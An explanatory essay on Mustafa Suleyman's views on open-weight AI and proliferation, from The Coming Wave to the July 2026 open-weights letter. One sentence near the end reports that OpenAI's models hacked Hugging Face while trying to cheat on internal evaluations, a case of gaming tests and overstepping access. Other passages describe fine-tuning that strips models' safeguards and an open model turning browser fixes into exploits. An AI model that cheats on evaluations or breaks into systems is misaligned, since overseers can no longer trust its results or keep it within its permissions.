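# Mustafa Suleyman on open-source AI models and proliferation

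## The argument of The Coming Wave: how technology spreads and whom it empowers

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology entrepreneur who builds artificial intelligence and has long warned about who might obtain it. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman later became a Google vice president responsible for AI products and policy. He then co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, and since 2024 he has run Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's in-house models. His views on publishing AI models drew criticism in 2023, around the release of Meta's Llama 2, and the issue came up again in July 2026, when Microsoft led an open letter on the subject. He explained the reasoning behind those views in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher.

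### What releasing a model means

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model does its task well. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer write that OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018 and that GPT-4, five years later, probably had over a trillion. Finding the right values is expensive, but once that is done, the model can be copied like any other file.

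A developer can keep the file containing a model's weights private or publish it. People use a closed model through the company's servers, so the company can refuse a request, ban a customer, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. Once the weights are open, anyone can download them, run them on their own or rented computers, and change the model's behaviour with further training, known as fine-tuning, which can remove its refusals. Suleyman and many others call this "open source", though the strict definition also requires the code and enough information about the training data to study and rebuild the model.

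A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The developer can delete the download page, but every existing copy is complete, works without the developer's knowledge and can be copied again. Safety updates reach only the people who want them. The same is true after a leak, as Meta found in March 2023, when its Llama-1 model leaked online within days of its debut.

### The argument in four premises

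1. General-purpose technologies have nearly always spread, because demand pushes their cost down and lower costs bring in more demand. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893; by Suleyman and Bhaskar's count some two billion combustion engines now run in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. In a later essay, *Containment for AI* (2024), Suleyman adds the printing press: one in Europe in the 1440s, around 1,000 fifty years later.

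2. AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of new or redesigned organisms) share four features that make them harder to control than most of what came before. Asymmetry means that a small actor can do harm, or exert influence, on a scale once reserved for states. Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies improve and branch out. They are omni-use, so a ban on the harmful applications tends to catch the useful ones. And they have growing autonomy: they act with less and less human oversight, in ways their makers can't always predict.

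3. Harmful power therefore reaches small groups and individuals faster than states can respond. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which an unnamed professor described DNA synthesizers that fit on a garage bench and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that a single person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

4. Societies must therefore try to contain these technologies, although they have almost never contained one before.

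Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment much more broadly than regulation, as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage, which in some circumstances includes stopping it from proliferating in the first place. The fourth premise doesn't follow logically from the other three, and Suleyman doesn't pretend that it does. He ends Chapter 1 by writing that containment appears impossible but must be possible, which is a statement of what is at stake rather than a forecast of success.

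His most detailed illustration of asymmetry is WannaCry, the malware that hit Britain's National Health Service and many other organisations in 2017, at a cost of up to $8 billion. According to *The Coming Wave*, American security services wrote the underlying software, somebody leaked or stole it, and hackers working for North Korea turned it into a weapon. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old, noticed an unregistered domain name in the code and gained control of the worm by buying the domain for $10.69, while Microsoft sent out patches. The case supports his point that a leaked file cannot be recalled, but it is weaker evidence against openness. The agency that held the code never chose to release it but failed to keep it secret, which is at least as much a reason to secure closed models better as a reason to oppose open ones.

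### Why nuclear weapons are only a partial exception

Nuclear weapons are an apparent exception to the claim that everything spreads. The United States used two in 1945, nobody has used one since, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman's explanation is that the nuclear powers followed a deliberate policy of non-proliferation and that the weapons are extremely complex and expensive to make. But in *Containment for AI* he calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", pointing to the thousands of warheads still in place, the new states that keep trying to build them, and a long record of accidents and near misses.

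AI temporarily meets one of the conditions that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and a great many advanced chips. Once a model is trained, the other factors favor its spread. It costs next to nothing to copy, as Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) stress in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, whereas each country that wants enriched uranium has to go through the costly process of making it. Private companies own the models, so a treaty between governments doesn't automatically bind the owners. Civilian and military uses overlap almost completely. Publishing a model's weights removes the training barrier too, since others can then use the model without paying to train it.

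A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma* draws a different lesson from the same history. The speaker argues that the only atomic bombs used in war were dropped while the United States had a monopoly, and that once other countries had them, the consequences of using one became too severe. If the same were true of AI, its spread would make it safer. That may hold between rival states, but it fits badly with the actors who worry Suleyman most, because deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against, and he expects AI to make attacks cheap and hard to trace.

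### Open research as engine and as problem

Suleyman argues that the wave is hard to stop because of incentives that include great-power rivalry, money, ego and what he calls "an open, distributed culture of research". *The Coming Wave* describes openness as the "cardinal ideology" of science and technology. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft regularly give away large amounts of intellectual property, and DeepMind learned early on that leading researchers chose an employer partly by whether they could publish there. Free tools such as Meta's PyTorch make advanced machine learning accessible to non-specialists. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly reports that Google and Facebook released the field's two main software frameworks as open-source code, and that Google engineers shared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Suleyman's own companies built on this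 shared work.

Suleyman now wants scientists to be less open. "Knowledge is a public good, but it should no longer be the default," he writes, and he asks researchers to pause before building and again before publishing. He calls for a "narrow path" between openness and closure that avoids both "openness-induced catastrophe" and a surveillance state. But he sets no threshold that a company could use to decide whether a finished model is too capable to publish.

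### Which of the ten steps survive a release

The book closes with ten steps toward containment, which Suleyman pictures as concentric circles moving outward from the code: technical safety, audits, choke points, critics who build, businesses with a purpose beyond profit, governments, alliances, culture, popular movements, and coherence among all of these. The steps most relevant to model weights have most of their effect before a model is released.

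| Measure | What Suleyman asks for | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Much more research, and a dependable off switch | Nobody can switch off copies on other people's machines |
| Audits | Outside checks on systems, and identity checks on customers of AI services | Auditors can still test the model, but downloaders are nobody's customers |
| Choke points | Controls on advanced chips and cloud computing, to buy time | They still slow the next training run; a finished model needs far fewer chips |
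| Licensing | Only certified developers build the most sophisticated systems, under binding standards, and they monitor live use | A licence can forbid a release in advance; afterwards the developer has little it can monitor |
| Treaties | Shared limits across borders, starting with an AI Audit Authority | One country outside the treaty can supply everybody |

Licensing is the strongest measure, since a regulator can attach conditions to the decision to publish. In a September 2023 interview, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman cited today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a case of successful containment through strict licensing. The comparison suits closed models quite well. It fails for open ones, because an authority that can ground an aircraft can't recall a published file. He had partly conceded this a month earlier, when he and Bremmer wrote that AI systems are not like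 cars or airplanes.

### "The AI Power Paradox" and the takedown proposal

In that essay, Bremmer and Suleyman write that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models that were less than one-sixtieth of its size and free to anyone. Midrange models already ran on computers that rent for a few dollars an hour, and phones would come next. Bremmer and Suleyman expected future large models to appear in open form two or three years after the leading laboratories had paid to develop them. This implies, though they don't say so, that a company that keeps its weights private delays the spread of a capability by a few years but does not prevent it. The case for keeping weights private therefore depends on someone using the delay.

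From the ease of copying they conclude that "once released, AI models can and will be everywhere", that a single malign model would be enough to wreak havoc, and that governance can have no gaps. They want three international regimes:

- a scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel, to establish facts and advise governments;
- arrangements between the United States and China to prevent an arms race and slow the proliferation of the most dangerous systems;
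- a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that watches over global finance, to react when something goes wrong.

The board would also be responsible for open-source AI. If somebody uploads an extremely dangerous model, the board should have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. "Some level of online censorship will be necessary," they write. They also suggest that the United States and China work together to build safety constraints into open-source software, so that models give less help with biological or chemical weapons, and perhaps to use "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation.

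A takedown order to a hosting site can make a model harder to find, which may reduce casual misuse. It won't reach the copies that people saved in the first hours, and determined users can fine-tune built-in constraints away. The essay itself says that even a government that controls the chips "can do little to stop the proliferation of those models once they are trained". Suleyman was more relaxed when he spoke to Axios, calling the internet "quite a well-policed environment", even for a model that anyone can download, though decades of film piracy suggest otherwise. That view is hard to reconcile with the alarm about irreversible release, which looks excessive if the internet is that well policed. If it isn't, the takedown power is a weak remedy.

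### Objections, and his replies

Reviewers first criticized Suleyman's proposed remedies. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, finds most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" and notes that Suleyman admits as much. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, call many of the proposals naive. They respond to his "Apollo program" for AI safety with the economist Richard Nelson's old distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was daunting but well defined, while international AI safety looks more like the problem of poverty. They also question who the "we" expected to carry out the proposals is. Suleyman grants that no functioning "we" exists and answers, in effect, that people should build one.

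The two sides agree that containment is difficult and disagree mainly about the size of the threat. If the third premise is right, even a poor chance of containment is worth a lot of effort. If it's wrong, the added surveillance and lost access become the more serious concern. Worley thinks the threat is overstated and faults Suleyman for passing over the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. One of Suleyman's replies is that such critics suffer from "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to face dark possibilities. This doesn't answer their argument, and Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether his own faith in containment is a case of the same aversion. His better reply is that each catastrophe may be unlikely, but the losses would be so large that even a slim chance demands attention. He told Axios in 2023 that he saw no real harm at that stage, and would rather act too early and slow some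 innovation than act too late. This position is consistent but hard to test, since a quiet year with current models isn't evidence for or against it.

Asymmetry can also help defenders, as Suleyman's own book shows. Its chapter on the four features uses the example of the Ukrainian resistance to Russia, in which a relatively untrained force armed itself quickly with affordable consumer technology and upset the calculations of a conventional army. Asymmetry favours the smaller party, which may well be the one under attack. Open weights, too, are available to a hospital's security staff as well as to the people trying to break in. Suleyman argues in *The Coming Wave* that technology is evolving faster than defensive measures, and that modern systems are so interlinked that an attack on one hospital can become an attack on a whole health system. He asserts this more than he shows it. The gap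 between attack and defence probably varies by field. A software repair can reach millions of machines within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute, so the worry looks better founded for biology than for computer security.

Under a licensing regime, the licensed firms would hold the power that containment keeps from everybody else. Suleyman was running one AI company when he proposed licensing and now runs a bigger one, which doesn't refute him but is a reason to scrutinize the proposal. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *"I support it only if it's open source" should be a more common viewpoint*, makes the opposing case that anything open source is naturally accessible to anyone in any country. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for a US military journal, accept the containment problem but doubt that the nation-state is the right instrument for solving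 it, because nation-states operate by competing. They think states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate.

Suleyman warns that frightened governments may watch everyone all the time, and that some corporations may outgrow many states. He and Bremmer warn of regulatory capture, and of a world in which most countries depend on a handful of rich companies and governments for access to frontier AI. He also wants treaties with adversaries and a share of corporate value paid to the public. In remarks that Axios reported in *New AI hype alert* (2024), he looked forward to knowledge production at almost no marginal cost, and said that it would be "widely open sourced and available to everybody". This would give the public the knowledge that AI systems produce without giving it the systems themselves.

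Publishing weights may not redistribute much power either. *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* examined models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and found that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it, and would have to spend a fortune on chips to build its successor.

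## The 2023 dispute over Llama 2 and the models to come

Suleyman had already angered many open-source developers by the time *The Coming Wave* appeared in September 2023. In July, Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and adapt. Suleyman wrote on Twitter that year that "naive open source - in 20 yrs time - will almost certainly cause catastrophe" if left unchecked. The date of the tweet is uncertain. Zach Stein-Perlman included it in a list of quotations he posted on 13 August in reply to a forum question, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (Leong, 2023), but he added to the list later, so the tweet may postdate his original reply.

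In early September, Rob Wiblin interviewed Suleyman for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Suleyman said he had taken "a lot of heat" and could completely understand the anger. He said he had been talking about future generations of models and stood by his claim, but he restated it more mildly. In the tweet he had predicted that catastrophe was almost certain. In the interview he said that releasing everything made a rapid spread of power "quite likely", which leaves open how much harm would follow.

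### What he told Wiblin

Suleyman thought the release of Llama 2 had not materially raised the risk of any catastrophe. "I think it's actually good that they're out there," he said of such models. He thought that letting people play with models and find out what they can and can't do had done more to get AI safety taken seriously than years of theoretical argument.

Suleyman opposed routinely open-sourcing every new generation of frontier models, including models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude on", or 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. He compared them to social media, which gave anybody the reach of a 1990s newspaper without a newspaper's accountability. Capable models, he argued, would do the same for people's ability to act. He proposed judging models by what they get done, for instance whether one could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business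 with a little human help. If everybody had such a model, he argued, individuals would start to have the power of organisations or even states.

His argument requires only a few malicious users. At The Economic Club of New York (2023) that October, he asked his audience to suppose that one person in 100 million wants to engineer a worse strain of Covid. That is about eighty people on a planet of eight billion, and cheap, easy tools will reach them along with everybody else. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he contrasted the 20 organisations then able to train powerful models with the 200 million people who might be able to within a decade. At the rate he supposed, the 20 organisations are unlikely to include such a person, but 200 million people would include about two. The weak point is the assumption that lack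 of a model is what holds such people back, since they would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

Suleyman didn't claim to know how to stop the spread. Somebody had told him that trying to do so was like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, and he called this "a very good rebuttal". When Wiblin suggested restricting open release right away, in anticipation of stronger models, Suleyman said that was "totally correct". By November he sounded more relaxed. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) quotes him as seeing "no reason to interrupt what's happening in open source". The two statements are compatible if he wanted an early rule that would apply only to later models, but he didn't say how capable a model would have to be for the rule to apply.

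### Did Llama 2 add any risk?

Suleyman judged Llama 2 by its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and information. He pointed out that much of the dangerous knowledge was already on the open web. Hong and colleagues later studied a version of this marginal risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

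If models two years newer than Llama 2 made no detectable difference, Llama 2 itself very probably made none, so Suleyman's judgement of that release looks right. He also told Wiblin that AI "clearly lowers the barrier to entry" for making a dangerous compound or pathogen, because it can coach people through problems in the lab. He called this "for sure true", but the trial did not support it for novices using 2025 models.

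But with 153 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, and the models it used are now more than a year old. AI companies were already more cautious in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce such weapons. Anthropic's statement was a precaution rather than a finding, and it concerned a closed model.

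Marginal risk also has a problem as a test. Comparing each release with what is already available, including the previous release, can make every step look small while the total risk keeps growing. Suleyman can therefore consistently approve of Llama 2 and oppose releasing every successor, but he needs a stopping point, and that point may move. *Thoughts on open source AI* argues against a blanket ban because the risk from a given model changes over time, so a release that is reckless today might be harmless decades later, in a world with far stronger AI.

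### Twenty years, or about five

The 20 years in the tweet are hard to reconcile with the much shorter timelines Suleyman gave elsewhere that autumn. He told Wiblin that companies would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and that open models would stay two to three years behind. Together, these estimates imply that an open model of the kind he feared would arrive in 2028 or 2029. In New York he expected models 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 within five years, and cheap open systems that give anybody "state-like powers" within ten. According to Newcomer's summary, he also expected to become concerned in maybe a decade.

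"Larger" here means trained with more compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The dates in the last column come from applying that growth rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Multiple of GPT-4 | Operations | When Suleyman expected it | On the growth trend |
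|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁷ | Early 2025, at Inflection | Early to mid-2026 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ | September 2026 | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10²⁹ | October 2028 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Suleyman's forecasts were early, but not by much. The least realistic was about his own company, Inflection, which expected to have 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips by December 2023. Running all of them for the full 18 months at 40 percent of their nominal speed would have yielded about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about twenty times the compute used to train GPT-4, rather than the hundred times he forecast.

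Leading companies mostly don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a closed model that xAI launched in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4 and is consistent with fourfold yearly growth. If that trend has held, some closed model has probably passed 100 times GPT-4's compute by late 2026. Reaching 1,000 times by now would have required more than sixfold growth every year.

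Open models are much further behind on this measure. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). By a standard rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Even if K3 used every parameter for each token, it would have needed about 120 trillion tokens to reach a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. That is several times the size of the largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2025. K3 actually uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them and was trained on 40 trillion tokens (both figures are guesses), its training compute would be about three times GPT-4's.

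But K3 scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports, though it lagged far behind in mathematics and in a British institute's test of cyber skills. So compute is a poor guide to when open models become powerful. A rule starting at a hundred times GPT-4's compute would almost certainly not have covered K3. Suleyman partly anticipated this in 2023, when he reminded Wiblin how small the models that matched GPT-3 had become.

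He was wrong about where such a model would come from. In New York he said that American chip controls would keep China from training a GPT-5, and that the Chinese were "not going to be able to catch up with us". Even if he had got an American or British ban on open release, it would not have applied to Moonshot, a Chinese company.

### Taking the danger out before release

Much of Suleyman's worry would go away if developers could make a model safe before publishing it and it stayed safe. He was fairly hopeful about this in 2023. When Wiblin said that anyone with the weights could trivially remove the safety fine-tuning, Suleyman answered that this was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise, and Wiblin backed down. But earlier research supports Wiblin's original claim. O'Brien and colleagues, summarizing that research, report that fairly little further training consistently undoes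 existing safeguards of this kind.

Suleyman's other idea has done better. He thought developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and that it would then be hard to put back, though he wasn't "100% sure". O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They flagged documents with a keyword list. In one variant, a small classifier checked flagged documents during the final phase of training, so that harmless science could stay in. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

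The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on harmless biology questions, which the team used as a proxy for the weapons-related knowledge it had targeted, but did as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. These results are good evidence for Suleyman's guess, but they have limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training text, so a well-funded group could use far more. A filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models are also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

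Filtering may work less well against other dangers, such as hacking, which draws heavily on the ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have. Weapons-related biology depends more on specialised facts that a model would need to have read. If that's right, filtering could make open release much safer in biology but do little for computer security, and a single verdict on whether "open source" is dangerous would be wrong for one of the two fields.

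### What the critics answered

A Politico briefing from the week of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park describes two camps (OpenUK, 2023). OpenAI and Anthropic leaned toward closed models, while Meta, Stability AI and EleutherAI built open ones. Most replies from the open camp addressed the closed camp in general rather than Suleyman. Many defended the models of 2023, which he had already agreed were fine.

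Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, addresses future models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published the essay on 10 July, before Llama 2 came out, in response to a white paper that proposed licensing frontier AI. He deliberately assumes that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model won't do harm, so regulators who want a guarantee must keep the public away from the full model and offer a restricted service instead. The few people with full access then have far more power than everybody else, and they can widen the gap by using the model to build better ones. He expects others to pay for their own training run (he puts GPT-4's cost at around $100 million) or steal the weights, which leaves the public facing rich companies, governments and thieves that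 are all better equipped than it is.

This is a serious answer to Suleyman, who told Wiblin that centralised power was an "equally bad" threat but never explained why containing proliferation should come first. Howard's argument about the eighty people is weaker. He writes that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that they will use AI to protect each other. That is true, but it doesn't help much if a single attacker can do enormous damage before the defenders respond. His better suggestion is to guard dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers, rather than the models. In New York, Suleyman similarly called for restrictions on exporting desktop DNA synthesizers. The two agree more here than their rhetoric suggests, and guarding equipment works whether or not the weights are public.

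Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looked defensible in 2023 but looks very poor now.

In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries criticises Suleyman without naming him, writing that "the founder of Inflection AI" wants to make high-end open-source AI illegal and to keep out competitors through licensing. This is an exaggerated but recognisable account of Suleyman's view of future models, but it is wrong about his view of Llama 2. Jeffries argues mainly from the record of ordinary software. He says that open code underlies most of the world's programs and is more secure because many people can inspect it. He notes that Microsoft's leaders once called Linux a "cancer", and that Linux now powers most of the company's cloud business.

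The record is impressive, but it doesn't apply well to model weights. One of Jeffries's readers objected that a model is opaque, more like a free program without its source code, which you can use but can't rebuild. Researchers learn a lot from open weights, but they can't read them line by line and fix a bug. Jeffries's better argument, which applies fully to future models, is that the people who run a trusted company leave, and their replacements may not deserve the trust.

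Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of fear-mongering and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He said that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. LeCun didn't name Suleyman, but the charge applies to him as much as to them. The point about control also holds for future models. LeCun's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms does not apply to Suleyman, who told Wiblin that the obsession with superintelligence had been a distraction and that people should focus on misuse.

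In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, the investor Martin Casado credits open source with fostering innovation and competition. Suleyman agreed, and called it "the engine of progress". Casado also wants policy to rest on data rather than speculative fears. That's reasonable for a rule about Llama 2, but if the danger lies in models that don't exist yet, the data won't be available until after their weights are released.

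### "Focus on the big guys"

Suleyman conceded the charge that his warning serves incumbents before most of his critics made it. He told Wiblin that the argument was "not great coming from someone like me", because he had raised a great deal of money, and that he had "a bit of a total conflict of interest". Inflection had taken over a billion dollars from investors, and people could use its model only through its chatbot Pi. Open models of similar quality would let anyone build a rival. He still thought he was right, and hoped that other people would make the argument too.

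Wiblin immediately agreed with Suleyman and pointed out that he himself didn't run an AI company. Later in September, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a longer version of the argument. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that the risks of some future models may outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers should then not open-source them, "at least not initially". It also looks for other ways to get those benefits, such as sharing a model without publishing it. This support doesn't make Suleyman disinterested, but the argument can be judged without relying on him.

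At Bletchley, Suleyman told reporters that regulation should first "focus on the big guys" because "we have all the resources, we're building the largest models", according to City AM's *Entrepreneur says 'focus on the big guys' at AI safety summit*. He called open source "a real conundrum", good for academics and small startups but also a way for anyone to have a huge impact on the world. His willingness to have his own company regulated among the first counts somewhat in his favour, although big companies can also bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. His answer didn't settle the question of open release, since Llama 2 came from Meta, one of the biggest companies.

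## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the positions around it

Kimi K3, the Chinese open model that scored close to the best American ones, started a political dispute in Washington as soon as it appeared. Moonshot AI unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The Trump administration had reportedly considered an executive order restricting American access to Chinese open models, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft,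 tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*.

On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter on its website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, and so did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on his own account. It started with 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 2 August it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

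### Who came late and who stayed out

OpenAI and Google weren't among the first 25 signatories but signed over the following weekend. This was a quick turn for OpenAI. Two days before the letter came out, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI feared the government dictating which models companies may offer. Weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market on security grounds.

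Anthropic never signed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his view in a post on the company's website on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". (The letter is slightly more cautious than his paraphrase, since the signatories write that openness "may be" an important path to safety.) Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but that bad actors are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario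 Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model.

Only organisations signed the letter, so Suleyman's name isn't on it, and he doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly. Microsoft's signature is poor evidence of his opinion. OpenAI also signed, although Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, argued on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

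### The letter's argument beside Suleyman's

The signatories begin with the record of open-source software, as Daniel Jeffries did, and write that the United States faces a similar choice with AI between openness and tight control.

Their first argument is that open models widen access. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on them without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. The signatories imagine frontier models reserved for "genuine frontier problems", with cheaper, specialised ones everywhere else. In 2023 Suleyman also called open source good for academics and small startups. His warning was about later frontier models, so it mostly doesn't conflict with the access argument. He and the signatories differ over policy. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but don't say at what level of capability a restriction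 would no longer be premature. Suleyman never named a level either, but he agreed with Rob Wiblin that governments should restrict release before the stronger models arrive.

The signatories next say that competition keeps the gains from AI out of a few hands. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, one of the signatories, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of the AI that American enterprises use in production through APIs. Suleyman shares the concern, having called centralised power an "equally bad" threat, but he was more willing to risk concentration than proliferation.

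The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft wants many models on Azure, its cloud service, so that customers have less reason to leave and no AI company grows strong enough to threaten it. These interests don't make the letter wrong, any more than Anthropic's closed business makes Amodei wrong. Suleyman's situation has changed since 2023, when he admitted that his warning suited Inflection. Microsoft, where he now works, can make money from hosting other people's open models.

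The argument from customer control is harder to reconcile with Suleyman's. An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes, and no supplier can cut it off. Suleyman worried about this same independence, because no supplier can cut off a terrorist who has a copy either.

The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which somebody has deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI had held back for extra safety testing. Suleyman and the signatories therefore agree that developers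 lose control of weights once they release them. He concluded that somebody must decide before release, while they conclude that prohibition is the wrong response. A government can take a middle course by requiring a test or a licence for the strongest models without prohibiting open weights.

They oppose prohibition mainly because, they argue, attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. Suleyman thought that attack was outpacing defence, and CyberScoop cites security experts who expect low-level criminals to be among the biggest beneficiaries. A finding from October 2026 supports the pessimists on one type of attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for sums of around $1,000. The developers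 had published the fixes before delivering them to users, which can reveal a flaw to attackers while users are still exposed to it.

That doesn't settle who gains more overall, because Firefox's developers can use the same model to find holes first, or ship their fixes sooner. But many defenders can already rent closed models that are stronger than any open one, and whose owners can at least try to turn attackers away. The signatories' point applies best to defenders who can't send their data to an outside company, or whom the closed developers refuse to serve. It is weakest in biology, where Amodei fears that a capable model could help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while defence would take years. Suleyman told his New York audience much the same in 2023.

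Finally, the signatories argue that many outsiders can examine an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways that nobody outside can detect. They had an example in OpenAI, which had just confirmed that its models hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal evaluations, as Forlini reports. Suleyman is closer to the letter on this point than on any other, since he believed that public experiments with models had done more for safety than years of theory. But the comparison with open-source software has the weakness that Jeffries's reader pointed out. Mozilla, itself a signatory, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the information about training data required by the strict definition.

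### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It was contentious in Washington that summer, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. The signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. They want narrow rules against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" rather than sweeping restrictions. Willison called this the one surprising part of the letter.

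Two months earlier, in a May 2026 interview with Semafor, Suleyman had taken a different position and refused to let Microsoft distill from existing models. Semafor paraphrased him as saying that companies relying on distillation are taking a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, and quoted him directly: "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge." He said Microsoft used "zero distillation".

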